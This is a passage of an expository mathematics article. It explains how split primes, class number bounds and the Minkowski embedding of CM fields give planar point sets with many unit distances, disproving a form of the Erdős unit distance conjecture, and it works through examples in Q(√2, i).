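The degree drops out of Sawin's calculation because f stays fixed while the primes grow. A rough estimate by Tao allows both to vary. Suppose the construction uses t prime numbers of size about T, and that each of them gives f conjugate pairs of prime ideals in K. Choosing one ideal from every pair gives about 2^(tf) steps. The window needs about T^(tf) points. Ignoring all other costs, we get

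number of steps ≈ 2^(tf) ≈ n^(log 2/log T) and log n ≈ t·f·log T.

The degree does not directly affect the exponent log 2/log T, but it offers another way to make n large. If f is fixed, n can grow only when t or T grows. Adding primes requires larger ones, since t different primes cannot all be much smaller than t log t. Then log T grows at least like log t, and the exponent tends to zero, as in Erdős's grid. If t and T are fixed instead, n can grow through f alone, and the exponent remains a positive constant.

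OpenAI's proof takes this second route, keeping a finite set of primes fixed while the degree of L tends to infinity. The common denominator of the unit vectors therefore stays fixed too, and a window of fixed radius R is enough. The number of points grows because there are more coordinates, each with a bounded range of values. In the square grid, which always has one complex coordinate, the denominator has to grow with n, and so does the radius measured in the original grid spacing.

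Arul Shankar, also a co-author of the companion paper, separates the change into two parts. The first, fixing the primes and varying the field, is familiar in arithmetic statistics, where mathematicians often fix a prime and count the fields in which it splits completely. He considers the second, letting the degree grow without limit, much less common, especially in problems set in a fixed dimension such as the plane. Tao cites a paper by Pohoata that calls using more primes "horizontal amplification" and using higher degree "vertical amplification".

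The difference also appears in sums of two squares within L. Alon and colleagues note that, for a fixed L and every ε > 0, the number of ways to write 4D² as a sum of two squares of integers of L is at most a constant times D^ε, where the constant depends on L. But if D is fixed instead, the number of representations can grow exponentially with the degree along an infinite tower of suitable fields.

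A fixed gain in the exponent beats the square grid only when n is very large, and small examples do no better than the grid. Understanding AI shows a set of 1,345 points, built in a similar way from a lattice in more dimensions, with 5,916 unit distance pairs. A 36 by 36 grid has only 1,296 points but 7,632 pairs with k = 65.

The estimate for growing degree is incomplete. With 5 as the only prime, it would give an exponent gain of log 2/log 5, about 0.43, but the theorem of Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter allows at most 1/3. The estimate omits the class number and the discriminant, which change only constant factors in a fixed field but can cancel the whole gain when the degree grows.

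## How split primes produce elements of absolute value 1

The estimate of 2^(tf) steps counts ideals, and an ideal is not yet a step between two points. Proposition 2.2 of OpenAI's paper turns a large share of these ideals into norm-one elements. Let L be a totally real field of degree f, and let K = L(i). Take t different primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4 and split completely in L, and let Q be their product. Suppose also that h(K) ≤ H^f for some number H. Then K contains at least

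e^(γf) norm-one elements u with Q²u in O_K, where γ = t log 2 − log H.

The term t log 2 comes from the choices available at the split primes, and log H accounts for the choices lost in passing from ideals to elements. When γ is positive, the number of usable elements grows exponentially with the degree, while their common denominator Q² stays the same.

### Many ideals in one class

The t primes give tf conjugate pairs {P, c(P)} of prime ideals in K. Choosing one ideal from each pair and multiplying them gives an ideal J. The 2^(tf) possible choices give different ideals because ideals factor uniquely into prime ideals.

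Each J satisfies J·c(J) = (Q), since one prime of each pair divides J and the other divides c(J). In Erdős's grid, a single Gaussian integer generates each J, but in a larger field J may have no single generator. The proof therefore compares the ideals J with one another.

The 2^(tf) ideals are distributed among h(K) ideal classes, so by the pigeonhole principle some class contains at least 2^(tf)/h(K) of them. Fix one ideal J₀ in that class. For every J in the same class, a single element β of K generates the ratio J/J₀. Now put

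u = β/c(β).

Conjugation inverts this fraction, so u·c(u) = 1. Because K is a CM field, this implies that u has absolute value 1 in every embedding. Alon and colleagues note that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had already used a similar pigeonhole argument to study class groups.

The field Q(√−23) is small enough to show the whole procedure. It is a CM field over Q, though not of the form L(i), and its class number is 3. The primes 2 and 3 both split in it, so choosing one ideal above each prime gives four ideals of norm 6. With four ideals and three classes, some class must contain two of them. In fact (1+√−23)/2 and (1−√−23)/2 generate two of the ideals, and the other two lie in the two remaining classes. The ratio of the two principal ideals has the generator

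β = (1+√−23)/(1−√−23) = (−11+√−23)/12,

which gives u = β/c(β) = (49−11√−23)/72. This has absolute value 1 because 49² + 23·11² = 72². Here Q = 6, and Q²u = (49−11√−23)/2 is an integer of the field, a root of x² − 49x + 1296.

### Why the elements are distinct and share a denominator

Both points follow from the factorisation of u into prime ideals. If J and J₀ contain the same member of a pair {P, c(P)}, it cancels in J/J₀, and neither P nor c(P) occurs in β. If J contains P and J₀ contains c(P), then P occurs in β with exponent 1 and c(P) with exponent −1. These exponents are swapped in c(β), so u = β/c(β) has exponent 2 at P and −2 at c(P). If J contains c(P) and J₀ contains P, the signs are reversed.

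The exponents of u show in which pairs J differs from J₀. Different ideals J give different exponents and hence different elements u. When J = J₀, u is a root of unity, which is also a valid step of length 1.

The exponents in the prime ideal factorization of (u) are all at least −2, and the negative ones occur only at primes above Q. Each of these primes occurs once in (Q) and therefore twice in (Q²). Multiplying u by Q² removes all the negative exponents, so Q²u belongs to O_K.

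The exponents of β are only −1, 0 and 1, so Qβ lies in O_K, and using β directly would give a smaller denominator. But β may not have absolute value 1. The ideal generated by β·c(β) is J·c(J) divided by J₀·c(J₀), which is (Q)/(Q) = (1), so β·c(β) is a unit of L that is positive in every embedding. In Q the only such unit is 1, which is why β had absolute value 1 in the example with √−23. But in Q(√2), (1+√2)² = 3 + 2√2 is another. If β·c(β) had this value, the absolute value of β would be about 2.41 in one embedding and 0.41 in the other. Dividing β by its conjugate removes the unknown unit but squares the denominator.

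Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* avoids the squaring by controlling the units directly. Two units of L have the same type if their ratio is the square of a unit of L, and Dirichlet's theorem implies that there are 2^f types. If the products β₁·c(β₁) and β₂·c(β₂) have the same type, their ratio is e² for some unit e of L, and β₁/(β₂e) is a norm-one element with denominator Q. Sorting by type as well as by ideal class leaves at least 2^(tf)/(2^f·h(K)) elements. The extra sorting reduces the count by a factor of at most 2^f, the same as using one fewer of the t primes, and replaces Q² with Q. Sawin also replaces the class number h(K) with the smaller relative class number h(K)/h(L).

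### The prime 17 in Q(√2, i)

For L = Q(√2) and K = Q(√2, i), we have f = 2. The class number is 1, so every ideal is principal, and we can list every element of absolute value 1 with denominator 17. The element α = (1+√2) + i√2 from the earlier example satisfies α·c(α) = 5 + 2√2, one of the two factors of 17 in L. Replacing √2 with −√2 gives α′ = (1−√2) − i√2, which satisfies α′·c(α′) = 5 − 2√2, the other factor.

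The four numbers α, c(α), α′ and c(α′) generate the four prime ideals above 17. Dividing α and α′ by their conjugates gives two norm-one elements, u = α/c(α) and v = α′/c(α′). The product and quotient of u and v also have absolute value 1. The table gives the value of each element in the two embeddings, both of which send i to i.

| Element | Exact value | Value with √2 ≈ 1.414 | Value with √2 ≈ −1.414 |
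|---|---|---|---|
| u | (−3+8√2 + (12+2√2)i)/17 | 0.489 + 0.872i | −0.842 + 0.540i |
| v | (−3−8√2 + (12−2√2)i)/17 | −0.842 + 0.540i | 0.489 + 0.872i |
| uv | (−15−8i)/17 | −0.882 − 0.471i | −0.882 − 0.471i |
| u/v | (1−12√2·i)/17 | 0.059 − 0.998i | 0.059 + 0.998i |

For u we can also check the absolute value exactly:

(−3+8√2)² + (12+2√2)² = 137 − 48√2 + 152 + 48√2 = 289 = 17².

The terms with √2 cancel, so the equation holds for either sign of √2.

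To count the norm-one elements with denominator 17, let x be any norm-one element for which 17x is an integer of K. Since x·c(x) = 1, the exponents of x at P and c(P) sum to 0 for every prime ideal P. At a prime ideal not above 17, neither exponent can be negative, so both are 0. At each of the two pairs above 17, the exponent can be −1, 0 or 1. This leaves 3·3 = 9 possible ideals, which are generated by the elements u^a·v^b with a and b equal to −1, 0 or 1. Two norm-one generators of the same ideal differ by a unit with absolute value 1 in every embedding, which must be a root of unity. The field contains eight roots of unity, so there are 9·8 = 72 elements.

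In Q(i), the prime 17 gives only one conjugate pair and there are four roots of unity, so the same count gives 3·4 = 12 elements. All 12 also belong to the larger field, and one of them is uv = −(15+8i)/17. Raising the degree therefore adds 60 unit vectors without changing the denominator.

OpenAI's proposition gives only a few of the available elements. It starts from four ideals, each with one factor from each pair. If J₀ is the ideal generated by c(α)·c(α′), the corresponding values of β are 1, u, v and uv, up to units. Dividing each by its conjugate gives 1, u², v² and u²v², up to roots of unity, with denominator 17² = 289. There are 8·5² = 200 norm-one elements with denominator 289 in total, because the exponents of u and v can each range from −2 to 2. A lower bound on the number of elements that grows exponentially with f is enough for the disproof.

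Adding a 16th root of unity gives another field of the form L(i), this time with f = 4. It has class number 1 and contains 16 roots of unity, and 17 splits completely in it, so it has 16·3⁴ = 1296 elements of absolute value 1 with denominator 17. The counts for f = 1 and f = 2 are 12 and 72.

This sequence soon stops being useful. In the next field, generated by a 32nd root of unity, 17 no longer splits completely, because only primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 32 do. The root discriminant also doubles at each step, from 2 to 4 to 8 and so on. The class number remains 1 for 32nd roots of unity, but rises to 17 for 64th roots, where f = 16, and to 359,057 for 128th roots, where f = 32. A proof needs fields in which the same primes keep splitting and the class number does not grow too quickly.

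### Bounding the class number

Suppose the root discriminant of K is at most A. Since K has degree 2f, its discriminant D_K satisfies √|D_K| ≤ A^f. Minkowski's theorem and a count of ideals of small norm then give an explicit bound on the class number.

1. Choose one embedding from each of the f conjugate pairs. Together they turn O_K into a lattice in f complex dimensions whose cells have volume 2^(−f)·√|D_K|. A nonzero ideal B is a sublattice whose cells are larger by the factor N(B), the norm of B.

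2. Minkowski's theorem concerns closed, bounded, convex regions that are symmetric about the origin. In 2f real dimensions, such a region contains a nonzero lattice point if its volume is at least 2^(2f) times the volume of a cell. We apply this to a product of f discs of radius r, which has volume (πr²)^f. The condition holds when r^(2f) = (2/π)^f·√|D_K|·N(B). So B contains a nonzero element x whose absolute value is at most r in every embedding. The norm of x is the product of the squares of its f absolute values, so it is at most r^(2f).

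3. Since x lies in B, the ideal (x) equals B·C for another ideal C of O_K. The norm of C is the norm of x divided by N(B), hence at most (2/π)^f·√|D_K|. Put X = (2A/π)^f, which is at least as large. The class of C is the inverse of the class of B. As B runs through all classes, so does C, and every class therefore contains an ideal of norm at most X.

4. The number of ideals of norm m is at most d(m), the number of ways to write m as an ordered product of 2f positive whole numbers. This holds because at most 2f prime ideals lie above any one prime. For m ≤ X we have (X/m)² ≥ 1, so there are at most X² times the sum of d(m)/m² ideals of norm up to X, with the sum taken over all m. Multiplying out shows that this sum equals (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)^(2f) = (π²/6)^(2f).

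Every ideal class has a representative among the ideals counted in step 4. It follows that

h(K) ≤ (2A/π)^(2f)·(π²/6)^(2f) = (πA/3)^(2f).

We can therefore take H = (πA/3)², which is about 1.10·A². It depends on the root discriminant but not on the degree.

OpenAI's model used the same two ingredients, with a finer estimate of the number of ideals. Alon and colleagues instead cite a bound from Armand Borel and Gopal Prasad, h(K) ≤ |D_K| for fields of degree at least 4, which gives H = A². Any of these bounds is enough, because the proof needs only some fixed H for the entire sequence of fields.

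### When the choices outnumber the classes

Combining the class number bound with the pigeonhole count gives

number of elements ≥ 2^(tf)/h(K) ≥ (2^t/H)^f = e^(γf).

γ is positive exactly when 2^t > H. Suppose, for example, that the fields K have root discriminant at most 100, so that H is about 10,966. Thirteen primes are not enough, since 2¹³ = 8192. With 14 primes, 2¹⁴ = 16,384 and γ is about 0.40. If L has degree 100, the guaranteed number of norm-one elements exceeds 10^17. This number grows with the degree, using the same 14 primes, provided that they keep splitting completely and the root discriminant stays at most 100.

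For small fields the guarantee can be empty. In Q(√2, i) the root discriminant is 4, so the formula gives H ≈ 17.5 and allows a class number as large as 307, although the true value is 1. With 17 as the only prime, γ is negative, so the proposition guarantees nothing, even though we have just counted 72 elements in this field. The proof can use such a loose bound because it can use enough split primes to overcome it. However, fields in which many prescribed primes split completely may have larger root discriminants, and therefore larger H, and the construction must keep log H below t log 2.

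If the root discriminant grows with the degree, a fixed number of split primes no longer suffices. This is the case in a simpler argument by L. Alpöge, which adjoins i and g square roots of primes to Q, so f = 2^g. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* (2026) formalises the argument in the proof-checking language Lean, including its pigeonhole step and class number bound. The logarithm of the class number is at most of order 2^g·g log g, which corresponds to a log H of order g log g. The number t of split primes must therefore grow with g, and the argument disproves the strong form of the conjecture without giving a fixed exponent gain.

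Minkowski's theorem can also replace ideal classes, as Tao explains in *A digestion of unit distance constructions*. Applying the calculation in step 2 to the ideal J itself, which has norm Q^f, gives a nonzero element w of J with |w|² ≤ (2A/π)·Q in every embedding. Since J·c(J) = (Q), we have w·c(w) = aQ for some algebraic integer a in L. Every embedding sends a to a number between 0 and 2A/π.

There are few possible values of a. The difference of two distinct integers of L has norm at least 1 in absolute value, so it has absolute value at least 1 in some embedding. By a packing argument, a can therefore take at most (1+2A/π)^f values. By the pigeonhole principle, many of the elements w share the same a. These elements have equal absolute values in every embedding, so dividing them all by one of them gives norm-one elements. The same w may belong to several of the ideals J, but Tao notes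 that this reduces the number of distinct elements by only a lower-order factor in his setting of fields generated by i and square roots. The argument doesn't use class groups, but it still relies on a controlled discriminant.

### High powers of primes above a single q

The proof can also make do with one split prime q. Alon and colleagues attribute this idea to Sawin, who had it after reading OpenAI's proof. Instead of choosing either P or c(P) from each pair, we fix a whole number k and choose one of the k + 1 ideals

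P^a·c(P)^(k−a), with a = 0, 1, …, k.

Each of the f pairs above q allows k + 1 choices, so there are (k+1)^f ideals J, and they all satisfy J·c(J) = (q^k). The rest of the argument is as before. Some ideal class contains at least (k+1)^f/h(K) of the ideals J, and dividing generators of their ratios by the conjugates gives as many norm-one elements. If J uses the exponent a at P and J₀ uses a₀, then P occurs in u with exponent 2(a − a₀). This is never below −2k, so q^(2k) is a common denominator. The condition for exponential growth becomes

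log(k+1) − log H > 0.

Lemma 2.2 of the companion paper allows several primes and a different exponent k_j for each pair. The number of choices is the product of the factors k_j + 1, and OpenAI's version sets every k_j to 1. The lemma applies to any number field that complex conjugation maps to itself, but Alon and colleagues remark that it is useful only for CM fields. A totally real field has no suitable pairs, and in other non-CM fields the lemma does not control the size of the elements in the other embeddings.

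High powers of a prime add few elements of absolute value 1 in Q(i). Only 4(2j+1) of them have denominator 17^j, and the count is the same for 5^j. In Q(√2, i), which has two conjugate pairs of primes above 17, the number is 8(2j+1)². For j = 10, the two numbers are 84 and 3528. When f grows and k stays fixed, there are (k+1)^f choices, and a single sufficiently large k makes this number larger than the class number in every field of the sequence.

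Using a single prime makes the fields easier to find, since only that prime has to split completely in all of them, but it requires a much larger denominator. In the example with root discriminant 100, 14 primes were enough with k = 1. If each has at most six digits, Q² has at most 168 digits. With one prime, k must be at least 10,966, so for q = 101 the denominator q^(2k) has about 44,000 digits. Five primes with k = 6 are also enough, since they give 7⁵ = 16,807 choices for each unit of the degree, which is more than H.

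Alon and colleagues use q = 101 in fields whose root discriminant is at most r = 2·3·5·7·11·13·17 = 510,510. They bound the class number by r^(2f), so k + 1 must exceed r² for the argument to give a growing number of unit vectors. The geometric part of their proof requires a further factor proportional to r, so they take k + 1 to be (18/π)·r³, rounded up. This makes k about 7.6·10^17. The common denominator, 101^(2k), has roughly 3·10^18 digits and is the same for every field in the sequence.

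## From a lattice in many dimensions to points in the plane

The split primes give a set U of at least e^(γf) norm-one elements of K = L(i) with a common denominator D, which is Q² in OpenAI's version. To get unit distances from U, we need a finite set of points in which many pairs differ by an element of U. We take the points from the numbers β/D with β in O_K, because adding an element of U to such a number gives another one. There are infinitely many of these numbers, so we have to choose a finite subset that contains enough of the pairs that differ by an element of U.

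### Why the integers of K do not form a grid in the plane

The choice is easy in Q(i) because different Gaussian integers are at least 1 apart, so a disc or a square contains only finitely many of them. When f is 2 or more, a disc or a square can contain infinitely many integers of the field.

Let K be the field Q(√2, i), a subfield of the complex numbers. The number √2 − 1 is an integer of K, and so are its powers, which shrink towards 0. The fifth power is 29√2 − 41, about 0.012, so its whole-number multiples come within 0.0061 of every real number. Sums a + bi of two such multiples a and b therefore come within 0.01 of every point of the plane. Higher powers give approximations as close as we like, so the integers of K are dense in the plane and every disc, however small, contains infinitely many of them.

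The same happens for every totally real L of degree at least 2. The integers of L form an additive group of real numbers with f independent generators. An additive group of real numbers either consists of the integer multiples of a single number or contains arbitrarily small positive elements, so a group with two or more independent generators must contain arbitrarily small positive elements. Alon and colleagues point out that, although O_K is an additive subgroup of the plane, it is therefore not a lattice there when K has degree 3 or more.

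### The Minkowski embedding

The small number 29√2 − 41 becomes about −82.01 when we replace √2 by −√2. A nonzero integer of K cannot be small in every embedding, so the crowding disappears if we record both values.

Choose one embedding from each of the f conjugate pairs of K and call them σ₁, …, σ_f. The *Minkowski embedding* sends an element x of K to the point

Φ(x) = (σ₁(x), σ₂(x), …, σ_f(x))

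in f complex dimensions. For Q(√2, i) we can let both embeddings send i to i, with √2 positive in one and negative in the other. The number 29√2 − 41 then becomes the point (0.012, −82.01), far from the origin.

For a nonzero integer β of K, the product of the squares |σ_r(β)|² over the f chosen embeddings is its norm, which is at least 1. Hence

|σ₁(β)|·|σ₂(β)|·…·|σ_f(β)| ≥ 1,

and at least one of the factors is 1 or more. Applied to the difference of two integers of K, this means that their points differ by at least 1 in some coordinate.

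The image of O_K is also spread through the whole space. It has 2f generators in 2f real dimensions, and they are independent because the discriminant is not zero. The image is therefore a lattice, whose cells have volume 2^(−f)·√|D_K|, as in the bound on the class number. Dividing by D shrinks the lattice by the factor D in each of the 2f real directions, so the lattice Λ of all numbers β/D has cells of volume

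C = 2^(−f)·√|D_K| / D^(2f).

Each element of U is a vector of this lattice, and all f of its coordinates have absolute value 1. For example, the element u from the field Q(√2, i) becomes the vector (0.489 + 0.872i, −0.842 + 0.540i).

### The window and its edges

The window is the set of points in f-dimensional complex space whose coordinates all have absolute value at most R, which makes it a product of f discs of radius R. It contains only finitely many lattice points, and we keep those.

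A small case with D = 1 can be counted by hand. Let ζ = (√2 + i√2)/2, an eighth root of unity. The integers of Q(√2, i) are the sums a₀ + a₁ζ + a₂ζ² + a₃ζ³ with whole numbers a₀ to a₃. For R = 2, the window contains 57 of them:

- the number 0;
- the 8 roots of unity;
- 24 sums in which two of the coefficients are 1 or −1 and the others are 0;
- 16 of the 32 sums in which three of the coefficients are 1 or −1 and the last is 0;
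- the doubles of the 8 roots of unity.

The 8 roots of unity are the only steps of length 1 without a denominator. All 8 steps stay inside the window from 0 and from each root of unity. Only 4 stay inside from a sum with two nonzero coefficients, 3 from a sum with three, and 1 from a double. Adding these counts over all the points gives 8 + 64 + 96 + 48 + 8 = 224 ordered pairs, or 112 unordered ones.

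In general, the loss at the edges depends on the overlap of two discs. A step u leads from x to x + u. Both points lie in the window exactly when, in every coordinate, x lies in the disc of radius R around 0 and also in the disc of radius R around −σ_r(u). The centres of these discs are 1 apart, because |σ_r(u)| = 1. Let ρ be the area of their overlap divided by the area of one disc. Elementary geometry gives

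ρ = (2R²·arccos(1/(2R)) − ½·√(4R² − 1)) / (πR²)

for R > ½. The step u therefore keeps a fraction ρ^f of the window's volume inside the window.

For large R, ρ is close to 1 − 0.64/R. This is below 1, so ρ^f shrinks exponentially as the degree grows. The size of U grows exponentially too, and we can choose R large enough that log ρ > −γ/2, which makes |U|·ρ^f at least e^(γf/2). In the earlier example with 14 split primes and root discriminant 100, γ was about 0.40, and R = 3.5 is enough. In degree 100, each point then has more than 10^17 possible steps. On average, about two in a billion of them, or some 560 million, stay inside the window.

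With a fixed R, we lose an exponentially large factor in the number of steps, but the number of points stays exponential in f. A larger window would keep more of the steps. Frisina's *Norm packets and unit distances* (2026), which states the geometric half of the proof as a separate theorem, obtains about Mn/4 pairs from M steps, which amounts to keeping half of them. To keep half the steps in every degree with a product of discs, R would have to grow with f, to about 0.92·f when f is large. The number of points would then grow roughly like f^(2f), faster than any exponential, while the lower bound for |U| grows only exponentially.

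### Averaging over shifts

The fraction ρ^f is a ratio of volumes, but we need the ratio of the numbers of lattice points, which can differ from it for a particular position of the lattice. For example, an interval of length 2.5 contains two or three whole numbers depending on where it lies, and the average over all positions is 2.5. In the example with 57 points, the window has volume (4π)², about 158, and the cells have volume 4, so the average is about 39.5. The unshifted lattice has many more points in the window than a typical shift.

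OpenAI's proof therefore shifts the lattice by a vector a and averages over all a. The shift doesn't affect the steps, since the difference of two shifted lattice points is still a vector of Λ.

1. Choose a at random, uniformly from one cell of the lattice. As a runs through the cell, the points a + λ with λ in Λ pass through every point of space exactly once, because the copies of the cell fill space without overlapping. A region of volume V therefore contains V/C points of the shifted lattice on average.
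2. For the window, V = (πR²)^f. The average number N of points kept is (πR²)^f/C.
3. Fix a step u in U. The pairs (x, x + u) with both ends in the window correspond to lattice points x in the overlap region, whose volume is (ρπR²)^f. Their average number is ρ^f·(πR²)^f/C.
4. Let E be the number of ordered pairs whose difference belongs to U. Adding up over U, we find that the average of E is |U|·ρ^f times the average of N.
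5. Suppose that every shift with at least one point in the window had E < |U|·ρ^f·N. Shifts without points contribute 0 to both sides, so the average of E would be smaller than |U|·ρ^f times the average of N, which contradicts step 4. Hence some shift has at least one point in the window and E ≥ |U|·ρ^f·N.

This shows that a suitable shift exists but does not identify it. It also gives no information about how many points the window contains for that shift, so we need a separate bound on their number.

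The cell volume C cancels in step 4, so the guaranteed number of pairs per point depends only on |U|, R and f. A field with a larger discriminant has fewer points in the same window, but the discriminant affects this guarantee only by limiting how large U can be.

### A smaller inner window

We can handle the edges more simply. If every coordinate of x has absolute value at most R − 1, then by the triangle inequality x + u lies in the window for every u in U. We can therefore count only the steps that start in the inner window of radius R − 1. The inner window's share of the full window's volume is (1 − 1/R)^(2f), which replaces ρ^f. The table compares the factors for one coordinate.

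| R | ρ | (1 − 1/R)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.391 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.873 | 0.640 |
| 10 | 0.936 | 0.810 |
| 100 | 0.994 | 0.980 |

Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* uses the inner window, and its argument works for any norm on the 2f-dimensional space, so the window need not be a product of discs. For a random shift, the expected number of points in the inner window is exactly (1 − 1/R)^(2f) times the expected number in the full one, so some shift gives at least this ratio of inner points to all points. This approach needs a larger window. In the example with γ = 0.40, R would have to be about 10.5 instead of 3.5 to keep the same share of the steps.

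Alon and colleagues average only the number of points in the inner window, then divide by an upper bound for the number in the full window. The cell volume no longer cancels and the discriminant enters a second time, so their exponent k needs an extra factor proportional to the root discriminant.

Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* selects the points by bounding coefficients instead. In a field generated by i and square roots, Tao defines the height of an element as the largest absolute value among its coefficients and keeps the elements of height at most H. There are about H^(2f) of them. Bounds on the coefficients and bounds on the embeddings imply each other, up to constants that depend on the field. For example, the embeddings of x = p + q√2 are p + q√2 and p − q√2, which add up to 2p and differ by 2q√2, so bounding both values also bounds p and q.

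### Projecting to one coordinate

We fix a shift from step 5 and let X be the set of points kept in the window. Each point of X has f complex coordinates. We keep only the first, which gives a set P of complex numbers, or points in the plane.

Projecting X onto the first coordinate merges no two points, so P has exactly as many points as X. Suppose that x and x′ in X have the same first coordinate. Their difference is a vector of Λ, so it equals Φ(β/D) for some β in O_K, and its first coordinate σ₁(β)/D is 0. An embedding of a field sends only 0 to 0, so β = 0 and x = x′. Projections usually do merge points. For example, if we project the four-dimensional grid of all points with whole-number coordinates onto its first two coordinates, infinitely many points land on each whole-number point of the plane.

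The projection is injective on the whole infinite lattice, not just on the points in the window, because the first coordinate of an element of K determines the element and therefore all its other coordinates. This holds even though the image is dense in the plane.

It remains to check the distances. If x and x + u are both in X and u is in U, their projections differ by σ₁(u), and |σ₁(u)| = 1. Their distance is therefore exactly 1. Different ordered pairs in X give different ordered pairs in P, because no points merge, and each unordered pair comes from at most two ordered ones. If n is the number of points in P, the number of unit distance pairs is at least

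½·E ≥ ½·|U|·ρ^f·n.

If K is a CM field and two points of P are at distance 1, their difference is an element of K with denominator D and absolute value 1 in the first embedding, and therefore in every embedding. If U contains every such element, the count of pairs includes all the unit distances in P. OpenAI's set U usually contains only some of these elements, but any further unit distances can only improve the bound.

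Any of the f coordinates would work equally well, so the same set X gives f planar sets, generally different, each with at least the guaranteed number of unit distance pairs.

Frisina describes the result as a cut-and-project model set, which mathematicians also use to describe quasicrystals. The first coordinate gives the position of a point in the plane, and the other f − 1 determine whether we keep it. Bounding those other coordinates also keeps the planar points apart. For Q(√2, i) with D = 17 and R = 2, the product of the absolute values of the two coordinates of any nonzero lattice vector is at least 1/17² = 1/289. The second coordinates of two distinct points in the window differ by at most 4, so their first coordinates differ by at least 1/1156.

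### How many points the window can hold

The conjecture compares the number of pairs of points at distance 1 with a power of n, the total number of points, so the size of n matters. The spacing of the lattice gives an upper bound on n.

Two different points of X differ by Φ(β/D) for some nonzero β in O_K. We know that |σ_r(β)| ≥ 1 for at least one r, so the points are at least 1/D apart in that coordinate. Around each point of X, take the product of f open discs of radius 1/(2D). These small regions do not overlap, because any two points whose regions overlapped would differ by less than 1/D in every coordinate. They all lie inside a window of radius R + 1/(2D). Comparing volumes gives

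n·(π/(4D²))^f ≤ (π·(R + 1/(2D))²)^f,

and hence

n ≤ (1 + 2RD)^(2f) ≤ (4RD)^(2f).

The last step uses 2RD ≥ 1, which holds because R > ½ and D ≥ 1. Since R and D stay fixed along the sequence of fields, n grows at most exponentially in f. The bound holds for every shift, so it applies to the shift from step 5 even if it has many more points than average.

The theorem is about infinitely many n, so the number of points also has to grow without limit. Each point has at most n − 1 partners, so the average number of ordered pairs per point is below n, and therefore n > |U|·ρ^f. With R chosen as above, the right-hand side is at least e^(γf/2), which tends to infinity with f, so n does too.

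The bound (4RD)^(2f) is loose because the denominator D = Q² is much larger than the geometry requires. Sawin's elements β, which all have the same product β·c(β) = α, do not need this denominator. We can instead divide each coordinate by the square root of the value of α there, and √α need not belong to K. With t split primes, each used once, lattice points can be as close as 1/√Q in all coordinates but no closer, so the factor D in the packing bound becomes √Q instead of Q².

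### The field Q(√2, i) with denominator 17

For K = Q(√2, i) and D = 17, there are 72 norm-one elements. With R = 2, we can work out all the quantities in the proof.

- The discriminant is 256, so the cells of O_K have volume ¼·√256 = 4. After division by 17 in four real dimensions, C = 4/17⁴ = 4/83,521.
- The window has volume (4π)² ≈ 157.9. It contains 157.9·83,521/4 ≈ 3,297,000 points on average.
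- The overlap of two discs of radius 2 with centres 1 apart has area 8·arccos(¼) − ½·√15 ≈ 8.608, compared with 12.566 for a whole disc. So ρ ≈ 0.685 and ρ² ≈ 0.469.
- The number of ordered pairs per point is 72·0.469 ≈ 33.8, which makes 16.9 unordered pairs per point.

Some shift therefore gives a planar set with at least 16.9 unit distance pairs per point. At that ratio, a set of the average size, 3.3 million points, would have about 56 million pairs. The inner window would guarantee only 72·(¼)² = 4.5 ordered pairs per point. The sharper form of the packing bound allows up to 69⁴ points, about 22.7 million, and the simpler form allows up to 136⁴, about 342 million.

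A good square grid of this size still does better. A 1816 by 1816 grid has 3,297,856 points. If we shrink it by a factor of √160,225, where 160,225 = 5²·13·17·29, each point far from the edges has 96 neighbours at distance 1. Points near the edges have fewer, so the grid has 116,339,936 pairs at distance 1, or 35.3 per point, more than twice as many per point as the new set. Enlarging the new set's window to R = 5 gives only 27.4 pairs per point, while the average number of points rises to about 129 million. With 72 steps, no window can give more than 36 pairs per point.

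The same calculation works for two other fields in which 17 splits completely and the class number is 1. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs per point in a square grid of about the same size with a well-chosen k.

| Field | f | Steps with denominator 17 | Average number of points for R = 2 | Pairs per point | Square grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(i) | 1 | 12 | 3,632 | 4.1 | 7.8 |
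| Q(√2, i) | 2 | 72 | 3.3 million | 16.9 | 35.3 |
| Q(16th root of unity) | 4 | 1296 | 680 billion | 143 | over 300 |

Sawin's scaling does better in the same field. The field Q(√2, i) has 32 integers β with β·c(β) = 17. They are the products of α or c(α) with α′ or c(α′), multiplied by each of the eight roots of unity. If we divide all integers of the field by √17 instead of 17, these become 32 steps of absolute value 1. A window with R = 2 then contains about 11,400 points on average and gives 7.5 pairs per point. A 107 by 107 grid with k = 1105 has about the same number of points and 10.2 pairs per point, so the grid is still better, but by less than when we divided by 17.

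### What a drawing can show

To illustrate the problem, OpenAI's announcement shows the old rescaled square grid, not the new construction. The programmer Bram Cohen writes in *The Unit Distance Problem* that pictures of the new construction are lacking because small examples have fewer unit distances than Erdős's grid, and large ones look like a cloud of points with no obvious structure.

The set of 57 points has eightfold rotational symmetry and is small enough to draw on a page with each of its 112 unit segments visible. A 7 by 8 grid has one point fewer but 142 unit distance pairs when it is scaled so that √5 grid steps equal one unit. The drawing shows how a lattice in four real dimensions can produce a pattern in the plane that is not a grid, but it doesn't show that such patterns have more unit distances than grids when the number of points is large enough.

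A comparison with a badly scaled grid can suggest otherwise. Globaia's *About this figure* describes a drawing of 625 points, all the combinations of four directions in the plane with coefficients from −2 to 2. According to the description, it already has many more unit pairs than a plain square grid. If the four directions have length 1, single steps along them give 4·4·5³ = 2000 unit pairs. Placing the two tilted axes at 45 and 135 degrees adds no others, while placing them at 30 and 60 degrees adds 800. A 25 by 25 grid with spacing 1 has only 1200 unit pairs, but the same grid with k = 65 has 3144.

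The set with 3.3 million points is already too dense to draw, since a picture 1000 pixels wide would have about four points in each pixel. It would look like an evenly filled disc of radius 2, because the window is a product of discs and its projection has the same average density everywhere. If the window were a Euclidean ball in f complex dimensions, the points would thin out towards the edge, with a density close to Gaussian when f is large.

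A reader cannot pick out the unit distances by eye. Around a point near the centre, about 1650 others lie at a distance between 0.9995 and 1.0005, but at most 72 are at distance exactly 1. Measuring the picture cannot separate the exact unit distances from the near ones, but checking whether u·c(u) = 1 can. The picture also leaves out the second coordinate, which determines which points belong to the set. Two points that almost touch in the picture can be almost 4 apart in that coordinate.

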